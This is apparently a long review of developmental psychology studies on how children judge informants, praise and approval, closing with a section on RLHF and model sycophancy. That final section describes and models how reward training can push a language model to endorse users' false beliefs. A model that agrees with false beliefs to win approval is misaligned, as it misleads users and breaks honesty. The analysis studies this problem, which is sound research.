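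Liu, Vanderbilt and Heyman used a better design, which varied people's intentions independently of the outcome. Children aged 5 and 6 saw someone try either to help or to deceive another person looking for stickers. Some of the helpers gave wrong directions, and some of the deceivers gave correct ones by mistake. When deciding whom to learn from, the children relied more on whether the directions had been right than on what the person had intended. They took intentions into account when judging what the person was like. Younger children might have answered differently.

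Another approach is to test whether children believe the people they like. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions* (2018), Annelise Pesch and Melissa Koenig tested 75 three- and four-year-olds with an experimenter who either kept her word or didn't. She gave each child worn crayons in a tightly sealed jar, and the child could use them straight away or wait while she fetched better art supplies. Every child waited. For some, she came back with a large new set. For others, she came back with nothing and apologised. She told a third group that she was keeping the best set for herself, but returned with another set they could use. She then did the same with stickers.

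Next she gave each child a marshmallow and promised a second one if the child waited for her to return. Of the children she had kept her word to, 72% waited the full 15 minutes, compared with 40% of those she had let down and 28% of those she had told she was keeping the best things. The children also divided paper coins between her and a stranger. Those she had kept her word to gave her the larger share 72% of the time, and the other groups did so about half the time.

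The broken promises did not reliably affect whom the children believed. When the experimenter and the stranger disagreed about which box contained an object, all three groups asked and believed each of them about equally often. Pesch and Koenig conclude that relying on someone to keep a promise is a different kind of trust from accepting what that person says about the world.

The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because even the children she had treated well did not prefer her answers, so there was no preference that broken promises could reduce. The children also had no reason to think that either woman knew where the object was, so the task may have been a poor test of whom they would believe when it mattered.

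The same result is more informative about liking. Children in all three groups rated the experimenter as more likeable than the stranger (averages of 4.9 and 4.1 on a six-point scale), but they didn't choose her box more often, as they should have done if children simply believed whomever they liked more.

Pesch and Koenig also describe an experiment by Hetherington and colleagues in which a member of the child's own group behaved badly. Preschoolers liked this person less and were less willing to share with her than with a neutral member of another group, but they were no less willing to ask her for information. A third experiment, by Landrum, Pflaum and Mills, found that children used both niceness and expertise to judge what people know, but used only niceness to make social judgments.

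Children can evidently separate liking someone from believing her, so liking alone doesn't explain why they believe the nice man over the mean expert. It could still contribute, especially among three-year-olds, who rarely suspect unkind speakers of lying. Four- and five-year-olds could be judging whether the speaker is trying to deceive them.

### Inaccurate people and inaccurate machines

Young children may be more forgiving of people than of machines that make the same mistakes. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, tested 180 Chinese preschoolers with an average age of just over four. Each child learned new words from a person, a robot or a voice assistant that had been either accurate or inaccurate. The children trusted the accurate machines and distrusted the inaccurate ones, but they trusted both the accurate and the inaccurate people.

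Children's trust in people resembles preschoolers' readiness to accept an inaccurate person's answer when nobody else has offered one. The new finding is that children did not extend the same trust to a robot or a voice assistant.

Experience could produce this difference. If the learner treats a new person as though she has already made eight true claims, it still tends to believe her after four mistakes. If it credits a machine with only two, then after four mistakes it gives the machine's next claim a 38% chance of being true. Most children have heard people talk far more than robots, so it would be reasonable for a few errors to reduce their trust in a robot more than their trust in a person.

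Children may also feel that they owe a person some trust. Pesch and Koenig suggest that children who accept what a deceptive adult tells them may be choosing to trust that adult, despite the evidence. A child who thinks of a voice assistant as just a device would have no such reason to overlook its mistakes. This idea has some support from Geng and colleagues, who found that children's beliefs about an informant's agency (roughly, whether it can think and act for itself) helped explain how much they trusted voice assistants and people.

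An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by having the person keep making mistakes. If children start with more confidence in people because people have usually been right, enough errors should eliminate that confidence. A child who trusts a person out of loyalty or politeness might keep accepting that person's answers long after the child has stopped expecting them to be true.

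## Do children discount praise that does not depend on quality?

An adult who tells a child that her drawing is wonderful is making a claim that may be false. If children treat praise as testimony, they should give less weight to praise from an adult who calls every drawing wonderful.

### Two teachers and two sealed envelopes

*Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018) tested this with tracing, because it is easy to see how closely a line follows a shape. Forty children aged 4 and 5 each traced two shapes with a marker. The experimenter put each tracing in an envelope, and the child did not see it again. The children then looked at two pairs of other tracings and said which was better in each pair. Asaba and colleagues kept only the children who got both right, so everyone in the analysis could tell a good tracing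 from a bad one.

Next, each child watched two videos of a boy called Johnny, who wanted to know which of his six tracings were good. Three followed the lines well and three did not. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about each good tracing and put a star on it, but said "Hm, this one's okay!" about each bad one. The other teacher said that all six were great and gave each one a star. Both teachers sounded positive throughout.

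The experimenter then took the child's own envelopes out of the room and came back with a star on each. The selective teacher had supposedly looked at one tracing and called it great, and the overpraising teacher had supposedly said the same about the other. The child had to choose her best tracing to show her own teacher while both were still in their envelopes. Of the 40 children, 29 (72.5%) chose the tracing the selective teacher had praised.

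Asaba and colleagues also asked 86 adults to choose between two hidden tracings by another child, and 87.2% sided with the selective teacher. When asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% of the adults named the overpraising one, but only 55% of the children did, which is no better than guessing. So the children discounted the overpraise, but they may not have understood why someone would give it.

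The selective teacher also praised less often, so children may value praise just because it is rare. A further experiment tested this with 23 four-year-olds, who compared the selective teacher with one who called the three bad tracings great and the three good ones okay. Both teachers praised half of the tracings. Seventeen children (73.9%) chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised, so rarity alone can't explain the preference.

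The samples were small, and each child made only one choice. If one more of the 23 children had picked the other envelope, the result would not have been statistically reliable. The result from the 40 children is firmer, but it is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 84%. The children also attended a university preschool, where adults give them a lot of support, and Asaba and colleagues are unsure whether children who receive more or less praise would respond the same way.

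### How much each teacher's praise is worth

Praise is informative to the extent that a teacher is more likely to give it to good work than to bad. To estimate this from six tracings, a learner can again start by treating every rate as equally likely. This amounts to adding one imaginary tracing that the teacher praised and one that she did not, for good work and for bad work separately. The selective teacher praised three out of three good tracings, which becomes four out of five, and none of the three bad ones, which becomes one out of five. Her praise therefore multiplies the odds that a tracing is good by

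$$\frac{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{praise}\mid\text{bad})}=\frac{4/5}{1/5}=4$$

The table gives the same calculation for all three teachers. The last column shows how confident the learner should be that the tracing was good after hearing the praise, if she had no idea beforehand.

| Teacher | Chance of praising good work | Chance of praising bad work | Effect of praise on the odds | Chance that the work is good |
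|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 4/5 | 1/5 | × 4 | 80% |
| Overpraising | 4/5 | 4/5 | × 1 | 50% |
| Reversed | 1/5 | 4/5 | × 1/4 | 20% |

Praise from the overpraising teacher doesn't change the learner's opinion of her work. That need not disappoint a child, because young children tend to think well of their own work. A child who was already 80% sure that her tracing was good would still be 80% sure after the overpraise, but 94% sure after praise from the selective teacher. The overpraise also can't help her decide which of her tracings is better.

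If exactly one of the two tracings is good, the odds that it is the selective teacher's choice are 4 to 1 when the other teacher overpraises and 16 to 1 when the other teacher's praise is reversed. The second comparison should therefore be easier, yet the children did about equally well on both. This may be chance, given how few children there were. The children may also have ignored the reversed teacher's praise instead of taking it as a bad sign, in which case the odds would be 4 to 1 both times.

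The children might have noticed only that one teacher was wrong more often, without comparing how each teacher responded to good and bad work. Calling a bad tracing great is a false statement, much like calling a spoon a duck. The selective teacher judged all six tracings correctly, the overpraising teacher three, and the reversed teacher none.

An experiment could separate these explanations with two teachers who are right equally often. Suppose three of six tracings are good. A strict teacher praises one good tracing and no bad ones, while a lenient teacher praises all the good ones and two bad ones. Both are right about four of the six. But the strict teacher's praise raises the chance that a tracing is good from 50% to 100%, while the lenient teacher's raises it only to 60%. A child who counts mistakes would trust the two equally. Under either explanation, the children in the original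 experiments treated praise as something that could be wrong.

### Good and bad verdicts on things children have not seen

Children seem much less discerning in other experiments. In *Trust in testimony about strangers* (Boseovski, 2012), 109 children aged 3 to 7 watched videos of people behaving well or badly, such as helping to build a sand castle or knocking one down. After each video, one speaker correctly called the person nice or mean, and the other said the opposite. The children then saw a picture of a stranger, whom one speaker called nice and the other called mean.

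The children agreed with the accurate speaker on 75% of trials when she said the stranger was nice, but on only 38.5% when she said the stranger was mean. 49% of the children said both strangers were nice, and only 27% agreed with the accurate speaker both times. This preference for favourable judgments is known as a positivity bias.

Accuracy still had some effect, as children called a stranger nice more often when the accurate speaker had said so (75%) than when the inaccurate one had (61%). The bias might also be a reasonable expectation that most people are nice. When Boseovski showed the same pictures to 24 other children who heard nothing about the strangers, they answered "nice" 87.5% of the time.

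That expectation is too weak to explain the results, at least for the ideal learner described earlier. After four true claims from one speaker and four false ones from the other, this learner favours the accurate speaker by 25 to 1. If she starts 87.5% sure that a stranger is nice and the accurate speaker says "mean", she should end up 78% sure that the stranger is mean. The children gave that answer half as often. They may have trusted the speakers' records less than this learner does, or, as Boseovski suggests, they may have thought it wrong to speak badly of someone.

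Expertise did not overcome the bias either. In the first experiment in *Role of Expertise, Consensus, and Informational Valence in Children’s Performance Judgments* (Boseovski, Marble and Hughes, 2016), 96 children, almost all aged 4 to 8, heard about a child who had drawn a picture or played some music, but could not see the picture or hear the music. An expert, another child who had taken many classes and practised every day, disagreed with one or three children who knew little about the subject. The participants sided with the expert about 95% of the time when the expert said the work was very good, and about 19% of the time when the expert said it was very bad. It made little difference whether one child or three disagreed with the expert.

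Older children could reject an expert's verdict and still recognise the expertise. Even after the expert said the work was bad, 6- to 8-year-olds wanted to learn drawing or music from the expert about 75% of the time. The younger children showed no reliable preference.

Children can also give more weight to a favourable verdict than to a pleasant personality. In *Trait or testimony*, Croce and Boseovski told 123 children aged 4 to 8 about a nice woman who said that a painting looked very bad and a mean woman who said that it looked very good. Both women had taken many art classes, and the children never saw the painting. About 79% of the children said that the mean woman was right. This proportion rose with age, from 54% of four-year-olds, which is close to chance, to 96% of eight-year-olds.

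The children still described the mean woman as mean, and 61% would rather have been friends with the nice one, so they had not just come to like the mean woman. When explaining who was right, three-quarters said something like "she said it was good".

A child could have a better reason for believing the mean woman. If mean people seldom praise anything, their praise is informative, like the selective teacher's. But if nice people seldom criticise anything, the nice woman's criticism is just as informative, and the two verdicts cancel out. Children who reasoned this way would rely on what they already thought about paintings. Few of the children's explanations suggest reasoning this elaborate, and the study gave them no evidence about the painting that could have made one answer correct.

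Praise can also make a teacher seem a better source of unrelated information. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, 169 Chinese preschoolers watched a cartoon boy finish four activities. One teacher praised him and gave him a present each time, while the other made neutral remarks such as "you have finished building". When the teachers later gave different names for unfamiliar objects, the youngest class accepted the rewarding teacher's name 80% of the time and the older classes about 70%.

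Nothing in the cartoon suggested that the praise was undeserved, so this teacher was not clearly overpraising. The cartoon also didn't show that she knew the names of objects. Because she gave presents as well as praise, the children may have been responding mainly to the presents.

### Does it matter whether children can check the work?

Asaba and colleagues suggest why these results differ from their own. Children in the earlier studies of drawings and paintings knew nothing about the work except what people said about it. They couldn't check who was right, so they may have relied on who was more positive. Children who can see how good the work is may notice when praise doesn't fit it.

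This works for the hidden painting, but less well for Boseovski's strangers. The children in Boseovski's experiment had seen the people in the videos behave well or badly, so they could tell which speaker had described those people correctly. Asaba's children could likewise tell which teacher had judged Johnny's tracings correctly. In both experiments, the children could check the speakers' earlier statements but not the last one.

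A more important difference may be the speakers' final judgments. In Asaba's experiments, both teachers called the child's tracing great, so the child was praised whichever teacher she believed. In Boseovski's, children sometimes had to accept that a stranger was mean to agree with the accurate speaker. The tracing experiments therefore show that children can choose between two compliments by considering who gave them, but not whether they would accept criticism from an accurate teacher over a compliment from an inaccurate one. To test that, both teachers would have to judge the same tracing, with the selective teacher calling it okay and the overpraising one calling it great.

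The wording of the criticism matters too. In their second experiment, Boseovski and colleagues told 48 other children that the expert thought the piece "still needs work" and had some mistakes, while the children with little training thought it was finished and had none. About four in five participants now sided with the expert, although they still could not see or hear the piece. So children don't always accept the more favourable verdict when they can't check it. They may object to harsh criticism in particular, or find it easier to believe that something has mistakes than that it is very bad.

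Children can also act on a favourable claim in a way that differs from what they say about it. In *Evaluating and Approaching a Strange Animal* (Boseovski and Thurman, 2014), the experiment with the zookeeper and the motherly woman ended with an invitation to reach into a crate that supposedly contained the animal. Among the younger children who did so, those who had heard the motherly woman praise the animal reached in faster than those who had heard the zookeeper praise it, even though their age group mostly said the zookeeper was right.

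If being able to check is enough to protect children from empty praise, they should reject it when they know they have failed. *Association Between Children's Theory of Mind and Responses to Insincere Praise* (Mizokawa, 2018) tested 72 Japanese children aged 4 to 6 with two stories, in which a puppet representing the child tried to copy a pattern with blocks and ran out of time. The teacher puppet said nothing in the first story and "great!" in the second.

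Mizokawa focused on the 52 children who rated the first attempt "not good". After the praise, 58% of them rated the second, equally unsuccessful attempt as good. They also reported feeling better, but fewer wanted to try a difficult pattern next (58%, compared with 73% after the first story). More than half thought the teacher had praised them because the work was good, and about a third thought it was because they had tried hard.

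The praise probably did not cause all of that change. Mizokawa selected children who had rated the first attempt low, so some would have rated the second higher anyway, and no group heard two stories without praise for comparison. The children who thought the teacher was praising their effort may also have been rating their effort. Still, the result suggests that praise for a failed attempt can be effective even when children know they failed.

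These children had only one teacher, and she had no record of praising good or bad work. In Asaba's tracing experiments, children saw two teachers judge the same kind of tracing differently, which made the overpraise easy to notice. Naming experiments with one informant differ from those with two in much the same way.

Children who did better on tests of understanding what other people believe responded more negatively to the teacher's empty praise. Mizokawa describes an earlier study in which an experimenter walked up to children during free play and said "great!" for no reason. Most two-year-olds smiled and seemed to agree, but most four-year-olds looked confused, and about half of them asked why.

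Older children may even take praise as a sign of low ability. In *You did incredibly well!*, 79% of children thought that a student who received inflated praise was less smart than one who received modest praise, and 83% thought that the student who received inflated praise had tried harder. Children who reason this way consider why the teacher gave the praise as well as whether it was true. But they may not apply the same reasoning to themselves. *Does teacher praise make children feel less smart?* reports no evidence that a teacher's praise made children feel less smart in two virtual classroom experiments with a total of 437 children aged 7 to 13.

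### When bystanders approve

Approval can also come from people listening to an informant. In *Children assess informant reliability using bystanders' non‐verbal cues*, Fusaro and Harris (2008) showed 4-year-olds two adults who gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Two bystanders nodded at one adult's names and shook their heads at the other's. The children preferred the names from the adult whose claims the bystanders had approved.

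Unlike praise for a child's drawing, a nod of this kind is a claim that the name is right. If the bystanders know what the object is, their agreement is good evidence, and the child, who knew neither name, had little other evidence to use. But she couldn't tell whether they were nodding because the name was right or because they liked the speaker. A bystander who nods at everyone is no more informative than a teacher who praises every tracing.

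Children rely on agreement less when they have other evidence. Boseovski and colleagues describe an experiment by Schillaci and Kelemen in which one person disagreed with a group about what an object was for. Preschoolers followed the group when both uses were plausible. When the group suggested something implausible, such as drinking from an object with holes like a sieve, 4-year-olds rejected the idea, but 3-year-olds showed no clear preference. In an experiment by Einav, 5- and 6-year-olds heard three people call a drawing one thing and a fourth person call it another. The children agreed with the three unless they learned that the fourth person had made the drawing.

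Children may sometimes agree with a group without believing it. Boseovski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Corriveau and Harris in which several adults gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. Preschoolers endorsed the adults' answer, but judged the lines correctly on their own after the adults had left.

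## How does approval shape what children themselves say?

Adults' reactions to what a child says are the closest human counterpart to RLHF, and their effect depends on what the adults approve of. If adults approve when the child is right, she would say mostly true things even if she only wanted approval.

### Rewarding a baby for making sounds

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1957 that children learn to talk because adults reward their attempts. In his account, adults at first reward any sound that vaguely resembles a word, and later reward only closer attempts. The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1959 that he found no support for the idea that children need this slow shaping, and textbooks usually treat Chomsky as the winner.

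Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, think psychologists gave up on Skinner too soon. Operant conditioning means making a behaviour more frequent by following it with something rewarding. Their main example is an experiment by Goldstein, King and West (2003) with 8-month-olds. For ten minutes, mothers smiled at their babies and moved towards them without speaking. One group did this whenever the baby made a sound, and the other did it at times unrelated to the baby's sounds. The babies in the first group made more and better sounds. Both groups of mothers behaved in much the same way, so the timing must have made the difference.

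An 8-month-old's babble isn't true or false, so the experiment shows only that approval can change how much and how well a baby vocalises. Sturdy and Nicoladis also discuss bilingual children, some of whom mix their languages more with a parent who shows understanding of both than with one who acts confused by the "wrong" one. (A study of French-English children in Montreal did not find this.) Here too, the parent is reacting to how the child talks, regardless of what the child is talking about.

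Sturdy and Nicoladis suggest that rewards might even explain selective trust, if children copy the people who have given them consistent feedback. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the conflicting-claims experiments, where the women on film never react to the child. For it to hold there, children would have to have learned from other people that copying someone accurate is rewarded.

### What parents approve of

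Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) checked whether parents expressed approval more often after their children's grammatical sentences than after ungrammatical ones. They used transcripts of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. They counted replies such as "that's right", "very good" and "yes" as approval, and replies such as "that's wrong" and "no" as disapproval.

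Parental approval did not shape what the children in Brown and Hanlon's study said. Parents approved or disapproved of what children meant and mostly ignored how they phrased it. When Eve said "Her curl my hair", her mother approved because she was curling Eve's hair. Sarah's mother disapproved of the grammatical sentence "There's the animal farmhouse" because the building was a lighthouse. Brown and Hanlon found it mildly paradoxical that children raised this way become adults whose speech is "highly grammatical but not notably truthful".

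They also tested whether parents misunderstand ungrammatical sentences more often, which would give children a practical reason to improve. The parents were no more likely to give an irrelevant or uncomprehending reply to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one.

Three families is a small sample, but Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, found the same result for approval with 40 mothers and their children, ten at each age from two to five. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, recorded four mothers with their two-year-olds and coded every reply. Almost all of the explicit approval and correction concerned the meaning or truth of what the child had said. For example, when a boy called Alex said "orange juice", his mother answered, "No. That one's not orange." The one exception was a mother who approved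 of her child's saying "please". If anything, approval was slightly more common after badly formed utterances.

Part of this result follows from what the researchers counted. "Yes" and "that's right" ordinarily express agreement with a statement, so we wouldn't expect parents to use them to praise a child's verb endings. Demetras and colleagues also counted a reply as a correction if it contradicted the child, and a reply can only contradict a claim. They left out approval of the child's behaviour, which parents usually expressed with "good". So the approval in these studies is mostly agreement with what the child has claimed. The transcripts don't show whether parents' smiles, hugs and general delight also depend on the truth of what the child says.

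Parents could instead have said "yes" to everything to keep a toddler happy, as the overpraising teacher gave every tracing a star. Sarah's mother, for example, could easily have left the farmhouse remark uncorrected.

### What a child could learn from this

If parents say "yes" more often to true statements than to false ones, their "yes" is evidence about the world as well as about their attitudes. A child who calls a building a farmhouse and hears "no" learns something about the building or the word, even if she only wanted her mother's agreement.

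There isn't much of this feedback, though. In the recordings by Demetras and colleagues, explicit approval made up an average of 15% of the mothers' immediate replies, and explicit correction 3%. One mother never explicitly corrected her child.

To see how much a child could learn at those rates, suppose that she makes 100 statements, 90 true and 10 false, and that her mother never approves a false one or corrects a true one. Her mother approves 15 of the true statements and corrects 3 of the false ones. The child should be certain about those 18. Of the 82 statements that her mother neither approves nor corrects, 75 are true and 7 are false. The child learns almost nothing from her mother's silence about these, because it raises the chance that a given statement is true only from 90% to 91%.

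Three corrections in a hundred may still add up, since a talkative two-year-old says a lot in a day. But the corrections are spread across everything she talks about, so few will concern a particular word she is unsure of.

Parents can also only approve what they believe. If they think that whales are fish, they will say "yes" to a child who calls a whale a fish. Their approval is therefore only as accurate as their knowledge, but they know enough to judge correctly what a child says about spoons, hair and lighthouses.

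None of this shows that children learn what words mean from approval, because a parent has to understand the child before she can approve. Eve's mother had to work out that "her" meant herself and that Eve was talking about her own hair. Brown and Hanlon describe parents as fitting a proposition to what the child said, then judging whether that proposition was true. So before the child gets any approval, her words are already connected to the situation well enough for her mother to guess what she means.

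The child also has to interpret the parent's response. Sarah may have known what a farmhouse is and mistaken the lighthouse for one, or she may have seen the building clearly and thought "farmhouse" was the word for it. A bare "no" is correct in both cases. To learn from it, she has to know which building her mother is looking at and what her mother thinks she said. Alex's mother told him which part was wrong, but not what the juice really was. A parent who says "No, that's a lighthouse" solves more of the problem, but she does so by supplying the name, which adds ordinary testimony to the disapproval.

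Some children also learn to talk without much of this attention. Sturdy and Nicoladis mention cultures in which parents do not speak directly to children until the children start to speak, but all typically developing children there learn to talk. They presumably learn their first words by hearing other people use them.

### Do parents correct grammar without saying so?

Brown and Hanlon's result became famous because it bears on a different problem, how children learn to stop making grammatical errors. Many two-year-olds alternate between "see the ball" and "see ball". Hearing adults say "see the ball" shows a child that the longer version is allowed, but not that the shorter one is wrong. Information that a sentence is wrong is called negative evidence. If parents don't provide it, something in the child's own mind must rule out the wrong sentences, and many linguists took the finding as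 support for innate constraints on grammar.

That was a broad conclusion to draw from a study of explicit approval and a narrow range of misunderstandings. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated their children's ungrammatical sentences more often than their grammatical ones, but mothers of older children did not. A repetition can confirm or question what a child said, depending on the mother's intonation, so Demetras and colleagues coded the two separately. All four mothers they studied usually continued the conversation after a well-formed sentence, but after a badly formed one, three of the four most often asked a clarifying question.

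When a child asks for a biscuit and a parent replies with a question, the child will notice the delay. Demetras and colleagues think this is why such questions could work as negative feedback, even for a child who knows nothing about grammar. But a two-year-old would have trouble telling what had gone wrong, because even adults find it hard. When a boy called Ben said "hat", his mother asked, "She has a hat on?" Six judges read transcripts of replies like this one and, except for errors of pronunciation, could not agree on whether the mother was reacting to the child's grammar, his meaning or his purpose in speaking.

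Chouinard and Clark (2003) argued that reformulations, in which an adult says what the child evidently meant but in the conventional form, avoid this problem. They followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults reformulated sentences with errors more often than they repeated correct ones, and they reformulated errors of pronunciation, word endings, word choice and word order at similar rates. Chouinard and Clark think that because the meaning stays the same while the form changes, children can infer that the adult is correcting them and see exactly where the error was.

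The children sometimes repeated the corrected part in their next turn or acknowledged it with a "yeah". They also objected when the adult had misunderstood them, which suggests that they were comparing the adult's version with what they had meant. This makes reformulations relevant to words as well as grammar, because adults also corrected word choice.

Morgan, Bonamo and Travis (1995), in *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, had already questioned whether such replies, which they call recasts, can serve as corrections. A child would have to notice that the adult's sentence nearly matches her own, take the difference as a correction, and then change her grammar. But adults also recast sentences that were fine, so a child who took every recast as a correction would conclude that some of her correct sentences were wrong. For example, a parent may answer "He turned the light on" with "Yes,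 he turned on the light".

Morgan and colleagues reexamined the speech of Adam, Eve and Sarah, looking at more than 9,000 uses of nouns such as "dog" that needed an article. The children left out the article in about 48% of them. If recasts work as corrections, more recasts should lead to fewer omissions over the following weeks. Instead, Morgan and colleagues found that recasts predicted less grammatical speech later, both for articles and for questions such as "What that can do?"

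Parents may recast most when a child is struggling with a construction, so I would not read this as showing that recasts do harm. But it is some evidence against the view that recasts get rid of the errors. It contradicts Chouinard and Clark less directly than it seems to, because they showed that children pick up the adult's version in the next turn, and a child can do that and still keep saying "see ball" for months.

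Gary Marcus (1993) objected more generally that parents' replies to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differ only in frequency, so a child can learn little from a single reply. He calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from her parents' replies that it was ungrammatical. Some of the differences may also come from how researchers defined the replies. Demetras and colleagues found that exact repetitions mostly followed well-formed sentences, but adults nearly always speak grammatically, so they would seldom repeat an ungrammatical sentence word for word even if they weren't trying to teach.

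Researchers still disagree about grammar, and much of the dispute is about whether children need this feedback, which is a stronger claim than that they can use it. Both sides accept that parents' explicit approval does not depend on whether a child's sentence is grammatical, and that children learn grammar anyway. This should make us slower to assume that children learn word meanings by being told "that's right" just because parents' approval does depend on whether what the child says is true.

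### Going along with the group

Children also say things that they have good reason to think are false. Haun and Tomasello (2011) tested 24 groups of four preschoolers, all aged four. Each child had a picture book showing animals of different sizes, and the children took turns saying aloud which size of animal was in a certain picture. They thought that their books were identical, but one child's book differed on some pages. Before her turn on those pages, this child heard the other three all give the same answer, which was wrong for her book. They were answering sincerely, because it was correct for theirs.

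Of the 24 children in this position, 18 went along with the others at least once. They might have doubted what they saw, or just not wanted to stand out. To find out which, Haun and Tomasello tested another 18 groups, using a lamp to signal how the child should answer. When it was on, she had to answer aloud, and when it was off, she pointed to the answer where the other children couldn't see. Twelve of the 18 children went along at least once when they answered aloud, compared with 8 when they pointed.

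If the other children had changed what a child believed about the picture, she would give the wrong answer whether or not they could hear her. If she answers correctly when they can't hear her, she must still have had the correct belief, or at least been able to recover it by looking again, so the pressure changed what she was willing to say.

A child who gave the group's wrong answer in private did not necessarily believe it. Eight children did this at least once, and they may have been persuaded by the group, wanted to be consistent with what they had said before, or made a mistake. The experimenter could also see the private answers, so a child who wanted to please the experimenter, and thought the experimenter agreed with the group, would have given the wrong answer both in public and in private without believing it.

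Corriveau and Harris (2010) found that giving children a practical task that depended on the answer was a better way to remove the audience's influence. In the experiment with the lines, 3- and 4-year-olds sometimes deferred to adults who were obviously wrong. But when the children then had to choose the longest of three strips to build a bridge, they relied on what they could see, even if they had deferred earlier. First-generation Asian American children deferred more often than white American children, which fits the idea that deference is partly politeness.

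The three-year-olds in Jaswal's sticker game also had something to lose, yet they kept looking under the wrong cup. The results probably differ because the strips were in full view and the sticker was hidden. A child can politely agree with the adults about the strips and still keep her own opinion, because she can look at them again. She has no opinion of her own about what is under a cup, let alone about the name of a sprinkler head.

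### Flattery and white lies

When older preschoolers have a reason to be nice, they adjust what they say to whoever is listening. Fu and Lee (2007) asked children aged 3 to 6 to rate drawings with and without the artist in the room. The youngest children gave a drawing the same rating either way, but many of the older ones rated it higher when the artist was present. They flattered both children and adults, and flattered teachers and classmates more than strangers.

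The rating a child gives when the artist is absent serves as the private answer. If an older child rates a drawing low when the artist is absent and high when she is present, the child's opinion of the drawing has not changed. The youngest children's ratings did not differ, but this is less informative because they may have been honest both times, or they may not yet have known that a low rating could hurt someone's feelings.

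In an experiment by Talwar and Lee (2002), an adult with a conspicuous mark on their nose asked children between 3 and 7, "Do I look okay?" before having a photograph taken. Most of the children said yes, even though they did not believe it. After the adult left, they told someone else that the adult had not looked okay.

Parents sometimes encourage children to tell white lies. Talwar, Murphy and Lee (2007) gave children aged 3 to 11 a disappointing present, and the giver asked whether they liked it. A parent had first encouraged some of the children to say they did. Most children said they liked the present, whether or not a parent had encouraged them, and older children did so more often. Detailed coaching from a parent helped children look convincing.

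So the same parents who say "no" when their child wrongly calls a building a farmhouse may approve when she tells an aunt that she loves the soap, even if she doesn't. Parents reward truth on some subjects and kindness on others, and by about five or six many children seem to know which subjects call for each. Brown and Hanlon recorded small children talking about hair, buildings and television, where a parent has little reason to prefer a falsehood, so their finding doesn't show that parents' approval is as good a guide to whether a present is nice.

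### When the interviewer wants a certain answer

Approval distorts children's answers most when the adult giving it has already decided what the answer should be. Garven, Wood and Malpass (2000) interviewed 120 children aged 5 to 7 about a man who had visited their school to read them a story. With some children, the interviewer rewarded false accusations against the man, for example with praise. These children falsely accused him in answer to 35% of the questions about ordinary misdeeds, compared with 12% for children who got no such rewards. For questions about fantastic events, such as the man taking them away from school in a helicopter, the figures were 52% and 5%.

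This is the closest thing in the literature on children to a reward for saying what the listener wants to hear, and a few minutes of it were enough to change the children's answers. It is hard to believe that half of these answers were sincere, since a child of six knows whether she has been in a helicopter. Yet the children repeated their accusations in a later interview, even though the interviewer had stopped rewarding them.

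A child who has learned that interviewers like to hear about the helicopter has good reason to mention it to the next one, even without a reward. She still expects approval, so the second interview did not show what she would say in private. The reasoning used for the lamp, that answers which persist without the reward look like beliefs, therefore does not apply here.

Leichtman and Ceci (1995) pressed children harder on what they believed. A man called Sam Stone paid a short, uneventful visit to a preschool. Some of the children had heard stories beforehand about how clumsy he was, and over the next ten weeks interviewers asked them leading questions about a torn book and a dirty teddy bear. When a new interviewer then asked what had happened, 72% of the 3- and 4-year-olds in this group said that Sam Stone had damaged the book, the bear or both. When asked whether they had actually seen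 him do it, 44% said yes, and 21% still insisted that they had when the interviewer gently questioned this.

The 21% who held to the story may not be the only children who believed it, since some of those who backed down could have believed in the torn book until they were challenged. Even a gentle challenge puts pressure on a child, though towards the truth, and a child who gives way to one adult's suggestion may also give way to another's doubt. The children who had met Sam Stone had only their memory of a two-minute visit to rely on, after ten weeks of hearing what he was supposed to have done, whereas the children who misjudged the lines could look at them again once the adults had gone.

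## What do models learn when human approval is the reward?

A language model trained on human approval learns to agree with people's mistakes or correct them, depending on which response raters prefer in that situation. The interviewers who rewarded false accusations wanted only one kind of answer, but people who rate a model's answers often prefer those that correct the user. The effect on the model's truthfulness depends on how often and how strongly raters prefer each kind of answer.

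Sycophancy means endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. For example, a model is sycophantic if it normally says that the capital of Australia is Canberra but says Sydney to a user who thinks it is Sydney. A model that gives everyone the wrong capital is mistaken rather than sycophantic.

### How training magnifies a preference for agreement

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically what happens to sycophancy at each stage of RLHF. In the usual kind of reward model, called the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their rewards:

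$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

Here *x* is the request and *r* is the reward. Two answers with equal rewards should each win half of the comparisons between them. An answer with one more unit of reward than the other should win 73% of the time.

If training on these rewards then worked perfectly, the language model would give each answer with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

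The term π<sub>base</sub> is the probability of that answer before this stage of training, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how strongly the training favors high-reward answers. At β = 0 the probabilities stay the same, and as β grows the model gives high-scoring answers more often.

Suppose a base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, so the odds of agreement are 3 to 7. If every agreeing answer earns one more unit of reward than every correcting answer, training multiplies those odds by *e*<sup>β</sup>. If every correcting answer earns one more unit instead, training divides the odds by *e*<sup>β</sup>.

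| Which answer earns one unit more | Agreement before training | At β = 1 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30% | 54% | 76% |
| Correction | 30% | 14% | 5% |

Training can turn a moderate preference among raters into nearly constant behavior in the model. At β = 5, the model in the first row would agree 98% of the time, although raters choose the agreeing answer in only 73% of comparisons.

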